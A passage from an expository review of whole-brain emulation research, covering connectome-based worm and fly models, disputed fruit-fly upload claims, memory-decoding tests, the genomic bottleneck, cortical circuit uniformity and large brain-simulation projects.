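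In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how much a connectome alone determines neural activity. They gave two artificial networks the same connections and connection strengths but different neuron properties, then trained one to reproduce the other's activity by adjusting only those properties. Knowing the shared wiring often did little to make the activity predictable. Recordings from a small subset of the neurons could remove most of the ambiguity, and the theory also shows which neurons are most worth recording.

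That is encouraging for animal research, since experimenters can record an animal's brain before they scan it. They have done so for the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, where nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons have both recorded activity and a place in the wiring diagram, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*. It helps less with people, because their brains are harder to record. Schons reports that implanted electrodes usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time and damage the tissue they pass through, while the optical methods that record a million neurons in mice need surgery and, usually, genetic modification. If a person's brain was stored without such a recording, it is too late to make one.

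Another way to find the missing numbers is to train the model on a task that the circuit is known to perform. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of 64 types of neuron from the fly's visual system and trained the resulting network to detect motion. The network predicted how real neurons respond. It had only 734 free parameters because neurons of the same type share them and the circuit repeats across the eye. But this approach produces a model of a typical fly's visual system. It would be hard to use for one person's memories, because nobody knows in advance what a correctly fitted memory circuit should output.

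### The worm as a test of the wiring

*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to model, because biologists have had its wiring diagram for four decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons could be activated with light and glowed when active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, or two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

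About 6 percent of the pairs responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected, and many pairs with a direct synapse did not. Randi and colleagues then built a model from the connectome, with the signs of the connections estimated from gene expression, and compared its predictions with their measurements. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, though, the fit had a negative $R^2$, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding new connections, improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

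Part of the explanation is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that diffuse through the surrounding fluid and reach cells the neuron has no synapse with. One pair of worm neurons has the machinery for an inhibitory synapse, yet the first neuron excites the second because of a peptide. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutant worms that cannot release most of these molecules. The mutants' signals matched the wiring better, though still not well. Mammals also have this kind of signalling, which a map of synapses does not show.

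The worms in the experiment were immobilised and less active than normal, and the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next. Some of the mismatch may therefore be noise. But the measured map predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did, so it evidently contains information that the connectome lacks. A more recent model, in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, covers only a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards.

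### The fly and the 91 percent

The fly model did much better. When Shiu and colleagues switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. After they shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neuron, previously thought to attract flies to food, would suppress feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed this.

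On 8 March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu now works, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual insect walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and eating.

The 91 percent almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper, which tested a brain model without a body. Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91 percent were right. Most of these predictions concerned whether activating one type of neuron makes a fly extend its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types would do so, and 10 of them did, along with 4 that it had predicted would not. It was therefore right about 101 types, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. Without this set of tests,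 Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84 percent. That is still impressive for such a simple model, but it doesn't measure how closely the virtual insect's behaviour matches a fly's. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) was still quoting the 91 percent as behaviour accuracy in December.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work more cautiously than the announcement. The team combined Shiu's brain model with an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from a few kinds of sensory neuron into the brain model and reads the activity of a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Real flies have more than a thousand of these command-carrying neurons. The brain model can turn walking or grooming on and steer a little, but separate controllers, trained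 to imitate the walking of real flies, move the legs. Much of the activity in the visual system was "decorative" and had little effect on behaviour.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that works on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body like this can hide a bad brain model. If the leg controllers turn any input into a plausible step, even random signals might make the body look like a walking fly. The foundation proposes comparing activity inside the model with activity inside a real fly. Eon Systems itself says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

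### Flies that play video games

The release of the male fly connectome in September 2026 led to many demonstrations, including fly brains that appeared to play Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined how they worked. The Beat Saber fly's creator had trained it heavily on one song, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or trained the connections themselves. Mineault concluded that most of the demos whose source he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and that the connectome was irrelevant to some of them.

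The same distinction applies to more serious work. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept the fly's pattern of connections, made the strength of each one trainable, and taught the network to add numbers such as 38 and 45. This shows that a fly's wiring can support learning tasks that flies don't do. But such training works against copying an individual, because it overwrites the connection strengths, which probably store much of what that individual learned.

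A month after Mineault's article, Minnick and colleagues published a stricter test. They used a connectome that includes both the brain and the nerve cord of one female fly, kept Shiu's published values for every parameter, and did no training. With the model not connected to a body, they stimulated 15 pathways with known roles, and 7 behaved as they do in the animal. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input synapses. One escape pathway failed because real flies also use a gap junction there, and it worked once they added one by hand.

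In a simulated body, the model reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources hidden behind walls. When the researchers rewired it at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, it reached 18 percent. The wiring mattered, but the simulated brain supplied only one number, which set how attractive the odour was. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and calculated the turn. After the researchers removed the mushroom body, the insect's centre for learning about odours, the model found none of the three sources in a test arena. When they replaced the mushroom body's output with a constant, the model found all three again.

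### Teaching a copied fly something new

By late 2026 two groups had added learning to whole-brain fly models, both using a well-studied circuit in the mushroom body. Each odour activates a small set of neurons called Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons that make the fly approach or avoid the odour. When an odour comes with punishment, dopamine weakens the active Kenyon cells' connections to the output neurons for approach, and the fly starts to avoid that odour.

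When Minnick and colleagues added this learning rule to their model, punishment made it avoid an odour, but it avoided the odour just as much if the punishment had come without any odour. In real flies, 5 to 10 percent of Kenyon cells respond to an odour, but in the model about two thirds were active all the time, so punishment weakened nearly everything. To get a real association, the researchers had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15 percent of what the scan implied. Then none of 20 simulated flies approached an odour that had come with punishment, while all 20 approached it if the punishment had come alone.

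In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) got further with a different fly's connectome. After training, the approach neurons' response to the punished odour fell from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3, while their response to another odour changed little. The model could then learn to avoid a second odour almost as well as an untrained model could, and it kept 88 percent of what it had learned about the first. But Asis had reversed the sign of 44 neurons, multiplied the strength of one set of connections by eight, written the learning rule and injected the punishment signal directly. With a multiplier of six instead of eight, the main effect was about half as large.

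Such adjustments are reasonable where the scan provides no data, but they can make the result look better than it is. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tests how conclusions about the fly's wiring change across many possible values of unmeasured properties. Tuning its mushroom body model until it learns tends to select values that make the real wiring look better than shuffled wiring. Measurements from living flies point to other values, for which the real wiring does worse. In 99 percent of the settings, it also made no clear difference which Kenyon cells received which odour signals.

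So connectome models can now learn, if someone adds the learning rule. This matters more for a species-generic emulation than for an individual one, which also has to keep the original brain's memories. Neither group tested whether its model had kept anything the scanned fly had learned. Such a test would have been hard because both models set a connection's strength by counting its synapses. If learning had weakened a synapse without removing it, the model would start with that synapse at full strength and lose the memory.

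Flies are also an easier case than humans. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of the fly's behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Recovering a fly's innate feeding reflex from its connectome is therefore weak evidence that a surgeon's training could be recovered from a human connectome.

### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

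In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. Schons describes the work as the closest anyone has come to a model of a whole human brain. The simulation used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours.

The researchers mostly guessed the wiring, extrapolating it from an MRI scan of one team member's brain at a resolution that Schons calls a million times coarser than a cell. (This must refer to volume, since a million cell widths would be about ten metres.) Each simulated neuron had 600 synapses on average, while a real one has five to ten times as many. The scan could not show individual synapses, so the model cannot contain that person's memories. The model also did not show the behaviour and learning expected of a species-generic emulation.

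The simulation does show that computing power is not the main obstacle. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with even the simplest neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data. That is within reach of a large data centre. For small brains the hardware is already cheap, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running the male fly's 166,700 neurons on one programmable chip. It is harder to find the right numbers to put into the model. The best recordings of a worm cover about half its neurons, or less than a third when it can crawl freely, because no software can yet follow its twisting body. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) stated at the end of 2025 that there was no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

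### Reading a memory from a static map

A more direct test of emulation's promise would be to recover one specific memory from a preserved brain without running the whole thing. Suppose that a fly had learned to avoid one of several odours before researchers preserved and scanned its brain. To find out which one, they would have to:

1. Find the synapses that learning could have changed, which are those between Kenyon cells and output neurons.
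2. Measure how strong each one is and estimate how strong it would have been without the training.
3. Trace the wiring from the fly's odour receptors to the Kenyon cells, to see which odour activates the cells with weakened synapses.
4. Work out from the affected output neurons whether the fly would approach or avoid that odour.

The second step is difficult because nobody can scan the same brain before and after training. The researchers would have to compare the fly's synapses with each other or with those of untrained flies, and they don't yet know whether a weakened synapse looks different. The third step requires that fly's own wiring, since the connections that bring odour signals to the Kenyon cells seem to be largely random. Similar weakened synapses could stand for vinegar in one fly and something else in another.

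Even the first step is out of reach for a person's memory of their first operation. That memory probably involves many cells across several regions, with no equivalent of the short path from the fly's nose to its Kenyon cells. A decoder would need to know how that person's brain represents operating theatres, colleagues and being nervous, and much of that representation is itself learned.

The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation run a competition called Aspirational Neuroscience, which offers $100,000 for the first decoding of a nontrivial memory, or another learned function, from only a static map of synaptic connections. At its third event, in November 2025, four papers judged to be progress towards this goal each won $25,000, but nobody had yet won the main prize. The organisers hope someone will win it within a few years.

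They have also had trouble defining success. Participants disagreed about what makes a memory nontrivial and whether a winner would also have to reconstruct the brain's own machinery for reading the memory. The second question matters for emulation because an outside decoder could succeed by learning a statistical signature, such as fear-conditioned mice having more enlarged synapses in one area. That would not help a copy of the mouse remember anything. The two foundations are now drafting example studies in several animals to clarify the requirements.

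The best results so far each solve part of the problem. Uytiepo and colleagues detected a memory's traces at synapses, but only with cells tagged in advance. Lappalainen and colleagues used a wiring diagram to predict neurons' activity in a visual circuit whose task they already knew.

### How to tell whether a copy remembers correctly

A faulty copy of a person might fill gaps in its memory with made-up but plausible details, as a language model trained on the person's diary would, and the person's family might not notice.

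Comparing the copy's answers with photographs and diaries would catch some errors, but only about things someone wrote down or photographed. It would also count some correct answers as errors, because real people misremember things and an accurate copy should make the same mistakes. The checker therefore needs a record of what the person believed. Someone planning to be copied could answer several hundred questions about private memories and seal the answers until the copy had answered the same questions. Nobody should use these answers to adjust the model, because a copy tuned to match them would pass without having remembered anything.

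The Carboncopies Foundation would rather test whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and sequences as the original's. This would be more convincing than good answers alone, but it requires detailed recordings from the living brain, which current methods cannot make in people. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to also cover responses to controlled disturbances, such as silencing a group of neurons. They note that the field has no agreed standards for such tests.

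One partial solution is to practise on brains whose contents are known. In its Brain Emulation Challenge, Carboncopies Foundation generates artificial brains on a computer, produces the kind of data a microscope would collect from them, and asks researchers to reconstruct the originals, so every mistake is visible. But an artificial brain contains only the mechanisms its designers put in. If real memories depend on something else, a method could get a perfect score and still fail on a real brain.

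A trained animal avoids this weakness, and the experimenters know what it learned. Sandberg and Bostrom's idea of training a snail or an insect before scanning it could become a fairly strict experiment. The experimenters would train each fly to avoid one of four odours, chosen at random, and keep the choice secret from the modellers. Each model would then have to avoid the right odour without further training. With ten flies, the chance of getting six or more right by luck would be about one in fifty. The modellers should also run a version of each model in which every synapse has the average strength for its type. If this generic version avoided the same odour, the preference would be innate or an accident of the wiring, not a memory the copy had kept.

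This experiment would take a lot of work, but it is no longer unrealistic. Proofreaders spent about 33 person-years on the first complete fly brain, according to Mineault, but the experiment could start with just the mushroom body and the pathway leading to it. Success would be the first real evidence that a running model can retain a memory captured in a scan. Copying a human life story would still be a long way off, because a fly's aversion to an odour depends on one known set of synapses and has a simple behavioural test. Most of what a person remembers has no known set of synapses and no simple test.

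Skills are easier to check than memories of events. A hospital that wanted a copy of a surgeon could watch the copy operate in a simulator, and would have little reason to care whether it remembered medical school. But the same test would work for an AI that had learned surgery from scratch, and its builders would never have to show that its inner workings matched any particular person's brain.

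## What a generic brain-based system must be given at the start

An AI that learned surgery from scratch would not need anyone's memories. According to Premise 3, it would need only an initial architecture and a set of learning rules. How much work it would take to provide these depends on how much intricate machinery a newborn's brain already contains.

### How much the genome can hold

A person's genes set a rough upper limit on how much of the brain's design can be inherited through DNA. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds at most two bits:

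$$3\times10^{9}\times2=6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\approx750\ \text{megabytes}$$

The lower estimate for the capacity of an adult's synapses, $4.7\times10^{14}$ bits, is about 78,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome therefore cannot list a strength for every synapse.

The genome also cannot list where every synapse goes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that picking one of $10^{11}$ neurons as a target takes about 37 bits. For $10^{14}$ synapses, that comes to $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits, or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador puts the gap at a factor of at least a million, slightly more than his own figures give.) The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough for such a list. According to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, it can hold about 200 million bits, while a table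 of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect takes only about 90,000.

Larger animals have to grow their wiring from rules. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size, and other rules guide a growing axon toward cells with a certain surface marker. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a plain list of the mouse brain's connections would fill roughly 10 terabytes, then describes how a far shorter code could produce them. As cells divide, their descendants inherit different patterns of gene activity. These patterns form gradients across the growing brain, and axons can follow the gradients.

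Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that the brain's algorithms can have at most "hundreds to low thousands" of functional components, few enough for researchers to work through one at a time. He bases this limit on the size of the genome, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body.

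This is an informal estimate, and it could be too low. Genes act in combination, so 20,000 of them could specify far more than 20,000 things. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* sorts the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,200 clusters, more than 5,000 of which are types of neuron. Several types may work together as one component, but a designer might have to study all of them to find out.

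The human genome can hold at most about six billion bits, six times what Turing guessed an adult mind would need. At the rate he assumed, his sixty programmers would take about 270 years to write that much code, instead of fifty. Specifying the brain probably takes far fewer bits, because a genome can be long without containing more design. The marbled lungfish, for example, has a genome over 40 times the size of a human's.

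### Is the cortex one circuit repeated?

Bostrom argued in 1998 that designers would need only a little of this inherited information, because the neocortex has similar layers, types of neuron and connections between them in different areas and even in different species. If the cortex consists of many copies of one circuit, designers have to get that circuit right only once.

He considered the objection that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no abstract language. He answered that the difference might be simple, such as dolphins lacking an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. He also argued that humans had outpaced other animals too recently for evolution to have built much detailed content into the new parts of the cortex.

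According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, early studies counted 80 to 120 neurons in any cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide, across several areas and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with about 270. Later work did not support this uniformity. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*, note that the standard circuit diagram comes from the primary visual cortex, where neurons are unusually dense and layers unusually distinct. They think areas with fewer neurons and less distinct layers are unlikely to have the same internal connections.

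Still, *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* finds that the many similarities between areas strongly support a common circuit. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, a review from January 2026, treats the circuit's variation between species as an open question. The cortex most likely contains a family of related circuits. A designer would then need the basic circuit and some rules for varying it from area to area, which is more than Bostrom hoped would be needed but far less than a complete wiring diagram.

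### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

A series of experiments on ferrets tested more directly whether different areas of the cortex can do the same job, which similar anatomy alone does not prove. On the first day after birth, surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, that normally passes sound on to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to visual signals. It contained patches of neurons that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, and its internal connections had come to resemble those of the visual cortex.

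In a later experiment, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the usual visual pathway did not significantly affect how well the ferrets detected light on the side served by the new wiring. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly impaired this ability, so the ferrets had been using that cortex to see.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that neuroscientists have read too much into these results. The ferrets only had to detect a light, so the test did not show that they used the new angle-sensitive neurons for anything. The original experimenters suggested that the primary sensory areas might perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Makin and Krakauer favour this explanation and doubt that every patch of cortex can take on any function. Nobody knows what would have happened if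 the surgeons had sent visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

This criticism is less damaging than it sounds for someone designing a brain-based AI. If sight and hearing use nearly the same circuit, the designer can reuse it for both, even if the cortex isn't infinitely flexible. But Makin and Krakauer also hold that an area's function depends on an inherited plan of its internal structure and its connections to other areas. The designer would need that plan too.

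### What early brain damage shows

Bostrom's other main evidence was that children often recover from brain damage that would permanently disable an adult. In most adults, language depends mainly on the left side of the brain. When a stroke destroys much of that side in infancy, language can develop in the mirror-image areas on the right and reach the normal range, according to *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*.

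Makin and Krakauer reply that the right side of the brain already takes part in language in healthy people. After a stroke, this existing system handles more of the language processing, so no unrelated area has to become a language area. They also note that recovery from strokes around birth is often poor and that most patients have lifelong neurological disabilities. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* found lasting language problems after damage to either side in childhood and adolescence.

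The most extreme cases involve the loss of half the cortex. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a study of 71 children who had one hemisphere removed or disconnected to treat severe epilepsy, at an average age of about seven. Their cognitive performance changed little after surgery, but epilepsy was already affecting them beforehand, so this does not mean that they performed as well as healthy children. Some people born with only one working hemisphere can also learn in many areas of thought. Half a cortex, connected to an apparently intact brainstem, seems to be enough for higher cognition.

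The evidence from early brain damage therefore suggests that a designer need not reproduce every part of the cortex exactly. This evidence applies much less to the older structures underneath. As Bostrom acknowledged, no other region can take over from the hippocampus, and people who lose it can no longer learn new facts or remember new events.

### What newborn animals can already do

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A spider can hunt as soon as it hatches and a colt can walk within hours of birth, which leaves no time to learn these skills from scratch. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

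He also explains why evolution would favour this. Suppose one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth, while another starts at 50 percent and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both end up equally capable, more of the first species will survive long enough to breed. Learning is an advantage if it eventually leads to a higher level, or if the animal has to know something its ancestors could not have known, such as where the local fruit trees are.

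Humans spend an unusually long time learning, so human infants may start with less than examples from spiders suggest. But inborn structure also helps animals learn. When young rats first explore outside the nest, neurons in their hippocampus begin to form a map by marking particular places. The rats are born with the tendency to form this map, but its contents depend on where they go. Similarly, human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn whose faces they are. Zador suggests that inborn circuits may help children learn language in the same way.

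A generic system could therefore need many specialised aids to learning as well as a general-purpose cortex. Some of these involve unusual learning rules. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes describes a mechanism that seems to explain the delay, in which a new taste sets off two chemical changes in certain neurons, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. A simple form of Hebb's rule would miss a link between events hours apart. Bostrom suggests that the brain uses only two or three learning rules, which looks too low if the brain has many such special cases.

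### Drives and reflexes

Hunger, fear, pain and many reflexes depend on the brainstem (the midbrain, pons and medulla) and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. These are among the least uniform parts of the brain. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* found the most cell types in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* sorts that region's cells, including support cells, into 452 clusters at a fine level and 52 groups at a coarser one. Nothing about these regions suggests that they consist of one circuit repeated many times.

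Explaining a single circuit in the hypothalamus can take decades. When a mother's young suckle, oxytocin neurons there fire together every few minutes, releasing the hormone that makes her milk flow. After researchers showed that oxytocin also acts inside the brain, they took another twenty years to explain how the neurons synchronize. A 2008 model finally reproduced the bursts, and it included chemicals released from the neurons' dendrites, which usually receive signals.

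Byrnes uses this example to argue that emulating neurons from the bottom up is harder than understanding what they are for. A designer who knows the circuit's purpose can replace it with an instruction to release a pulse every few minutes during suckling. An AI would not need to produce milk, or have most of the machinery for controlling body temperature or digestion. A designer therefore has to supply less than the complexity of the hypothalamus suggests.

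It is less clear which drives the designer could leave out. Human infants look at faces, listen to voices, imitate people and want attention, all of which affect what they learn. An AI with a perfect copy of the cortex but no such interests might learn something different, or very little. Nobody has a complete list of the drives a human-like learner needs, and testing a candidate list could require raising one system after another. This is probably the most serious gap in premise 3, because a drive that is simple to write down can still be hard to discover.

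### Short codes and long searches

Because the genome is small, we know that a short description of an infant's brain exists, given the right biological surroundings. That description may still be hard to find or use. Zador gives the example of a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. The rule fits in one sentence, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of computing.

Zador estimates that natural selection tested rules for wiring brains on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. He calls this an outer loop of learning and each animal's own learning the inner loop. If designers had to repeat the outer loop, the generic route would lose much of its advantage over copying a particular brain.

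Researchers can take a shortcut by studying brains that evolution has already produced. Reading the genome is cheap but not enough, because genes work through a growing body, where cells divide, move, exchange chemical signals and become electrically active before birth. The egg and the womb also affect the result. To get from the genome to an initial architecture, researchers would have to simulate all this growth or find simpler rules with the same outcome. They could instead measure the brains of newborn animals and infants, but they would then have to work out which features matter for learning.

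### Squeezing a network through a small code

Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small code could give an artificial network useful abilities before it learned anything. A large network, the p-network, did a task such as recognising handwritten digits. A small network, the g-network, stood in for the genome and generated the p-network's connections.

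Each neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits, a little like the markers on the surface of a real neuron. The g-network took the labels of two neurons and gave the strength of the connection between them. In the digit experiment, training went as follows:

1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as well as it can.
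3. Replace the large network's connections with the g-network's approximation.
4. Repeat 500 times.

The aim was to find a code $G$ that makes the following quantity small:

$$J=E_0(G)+\gamma H(G)$$

Here $E_0(G)$ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, $H(G)$ is the size of the code, and $\gamma$ sets how much size matters. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size for the code and then reduced the error as far as they could.

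| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers generated a network with 636,010 numbers. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy before training fell to the 10 percent expected from guessing, so the particular arrangement mattered. They also compressed a network that played the video game BeamRider about 3,500-fold, and from its first game it still played almost as well as before compression.

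These results are impressive for inborn ability but less so for learning. On the photographs, a compressed network started with higher accuracy but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had already reached that accuracy. Starting from the digit-task code slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing, as if the network first had to forget the digits. Some knowledge did transfer. A network that received only its first layer from the photograph code took 3.2 passes through a set of house-number images to reach 50 percent accuracy, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly from the trained network.

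The most encouraging result for a system that has to adapt came from a simulated running animal. With ordinary training, it often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on its back. The compressed networks learned only conventional running, and they adapted much faster than networks copied without compression when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. Compressing the design into a small code seems to have removed tricks that worked only in the original conditions.

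The experiments don't show that a good code is easy to find. Shuvaev and colleagues got each code by repeatedly training the full-sized network with gradients, which show how to adjust every connection to reduce the error. Evolution cannot pass an animal's learned synaptic changes on to its offspring. Brains would also need roughly 600,000-fold compression by Zador's figures, much more than any network in the study. The method can in principle handle larger networks, because the shortest possible neuron label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but a usable code for a brain might have to be much longer than this minimum suggests.

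### Growing larger networks from reusable parts

Later experiments used small codes to build networks out of repeated parts. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to determine whether the last $N$ digits in a stream of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. They trained one module for $N=2$, then added a copy of it each time $N$ went up by one. A small g-network generated the connections between modules. With 80 neurons in each module, reaching $N=40$ by ordinary training means learning about 243,000 of these connections. The g-network needed far fewer adjustable numbers, and that total stayed nearly constant as $N$ grew. With smaller modules, the generated networks also tolerated random errors in their connections better.

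This is a working example of what Bostrom hoped the cortex would be like, with one circuit copied many times and a short rule for joining the copies. But the task was chosen to suit this design, since each extra digit needs one more step of the same kind. Seeing, speaking and planning may not divide so easily into repeated steps.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) studied networks grown from a compact artificial genome. They had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired networks, and their initial wiring mattered more than their ability to change during their lifetime. The exact figure is uncertain because the comparison included only 65 competent random networks, whose connection strengths also followed a different distribution. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (November 2026) added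 a changing set of neurons. Its generator uses the network's geometry and age to produce connections that keep behaviour stable at each stage of development.

*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes an approach closer to what neuroscientists can measure, in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities that one type of neuron connects to another nearby. The resulting spiking networks could do simple computations and control movement without training. Researchers can estimate such probabilities from small tissue samples, so this result is some of the best evidence that general knowledge of wiring could give a system useful starting abilities. All these networks remain tiny compared with a brain, and none developed anything like a child's range of skills.

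### Large simulations of the brain

The largest brain-modelling projects mostly tried to assemble biological detail rather than find a compact starting point. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005. Bostrom reported that year that it aimed to build an accurate model of a 10,000-neuron column of cortex within two or three years. It eventually turned to the whole mouse brain, for which the project's *Press Resources* gives totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses.

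The Blue Brain Project, which ended in 2024, lists its achievements in *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*. They include software that can grow realistic neurons, place them in each brain region, connect them and simulate their activity. The models represent average mouse tissue, not a particular mouse, so they are closer to a species-generic emulation than to an individual one. The achievements do not include a simulated mouse that learned or behaved like a real one. An independent foundation has offered the tools to other researchers since 2025.

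In 2009 Markram told a TED audience that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, as *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) recalled. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project for major funding in 2013. According to Nautilus, the project's main method was to put as much detailed data as possible into a computer and see what emerged.

In 2014 the project's leaders cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. A larger board replaced the three-person leadership the following year. The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a whole human brain. It had involved about 500 scientists and received €607 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

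The Human Brain Project produced useful work, including detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and a model of hippocampal area CA1 with around 5 million neurons. A clinical trial with 356 patients was testing whether personalised brain models could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* announced a favourable official review, though EBRAINS is the project's successor. EBRAINS provides data and simulation tools, with a further phase of work from 2024 to 2026. But Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left the project, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough in ten years and that there wasn't one.

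These projects tested whether researchers could collect, organise and simulate brain data on a huge scale. They gave little evidence about premise 3, because they did not try to find the smallest set of structures and rules that could learn as an infant does. Their failure to produce a mind suggests that adding detail and waiting for the important principles to appear is a poor way to find such a set, but it doesn't show that the set is complicated.

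### Smaller models with a theory

In 2012, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada introduced Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million simulated neurons. Different groups of neurons handled vision, working memory, the choice of actions and control of a simulated arm. Spaun took images of digits as input and wrote its answers with the arm. It could switch between eight tasks, such as copying a digit, recalling a list and completing a number pattern, without any change to the model.

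Blue Brain simulated 28 times as many neurons as Spaun, but Spaun was a better test of general principles because its designers had a theory of how the parts should work together and gave it specific tasks. They calculated most of its connection strengths in advance, though, so Spaun showed that a brain-like architecture could perform several tasks but not that it could learn them from experience.

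The Thousand Brains Project puts more weight on learning. It grew out of Numenta, a company co-founded by the computer engineer Jeff Hawkins, who takes the idea of a repeated cortical circuit very literally. He proposes that each small column of cortex learns its own models of whole objects, and that the columns then vote on what they are sensing. The project's software, Monty, moves a sensor over an object and learns which features the object has and where they are. This tests a general principle directly, but learning the shape of a mug falls far short of learning what people use mugs for.

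Using neuromorphic hardware would affect how fast and cheaply a brain-based AI runs, but would do little to settle what to put in it. The Conversation describes a brain-inspired computer with a million processor cores that the Human Brain Project helped to develop. In a debate covered by Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?*, Bill Dally of the chip company NVIDIA argued that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers, though useful for simulating biology. Supporters of neuromorphic systems pointed to medical devices such as prosthetics.

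### Bostrom's forecast for 2012

Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012, not that they would fully understand the brain. The computing power arrived roughly as he predicted. He estimated that a human-level mind would need between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second, and by 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed the lower figure.

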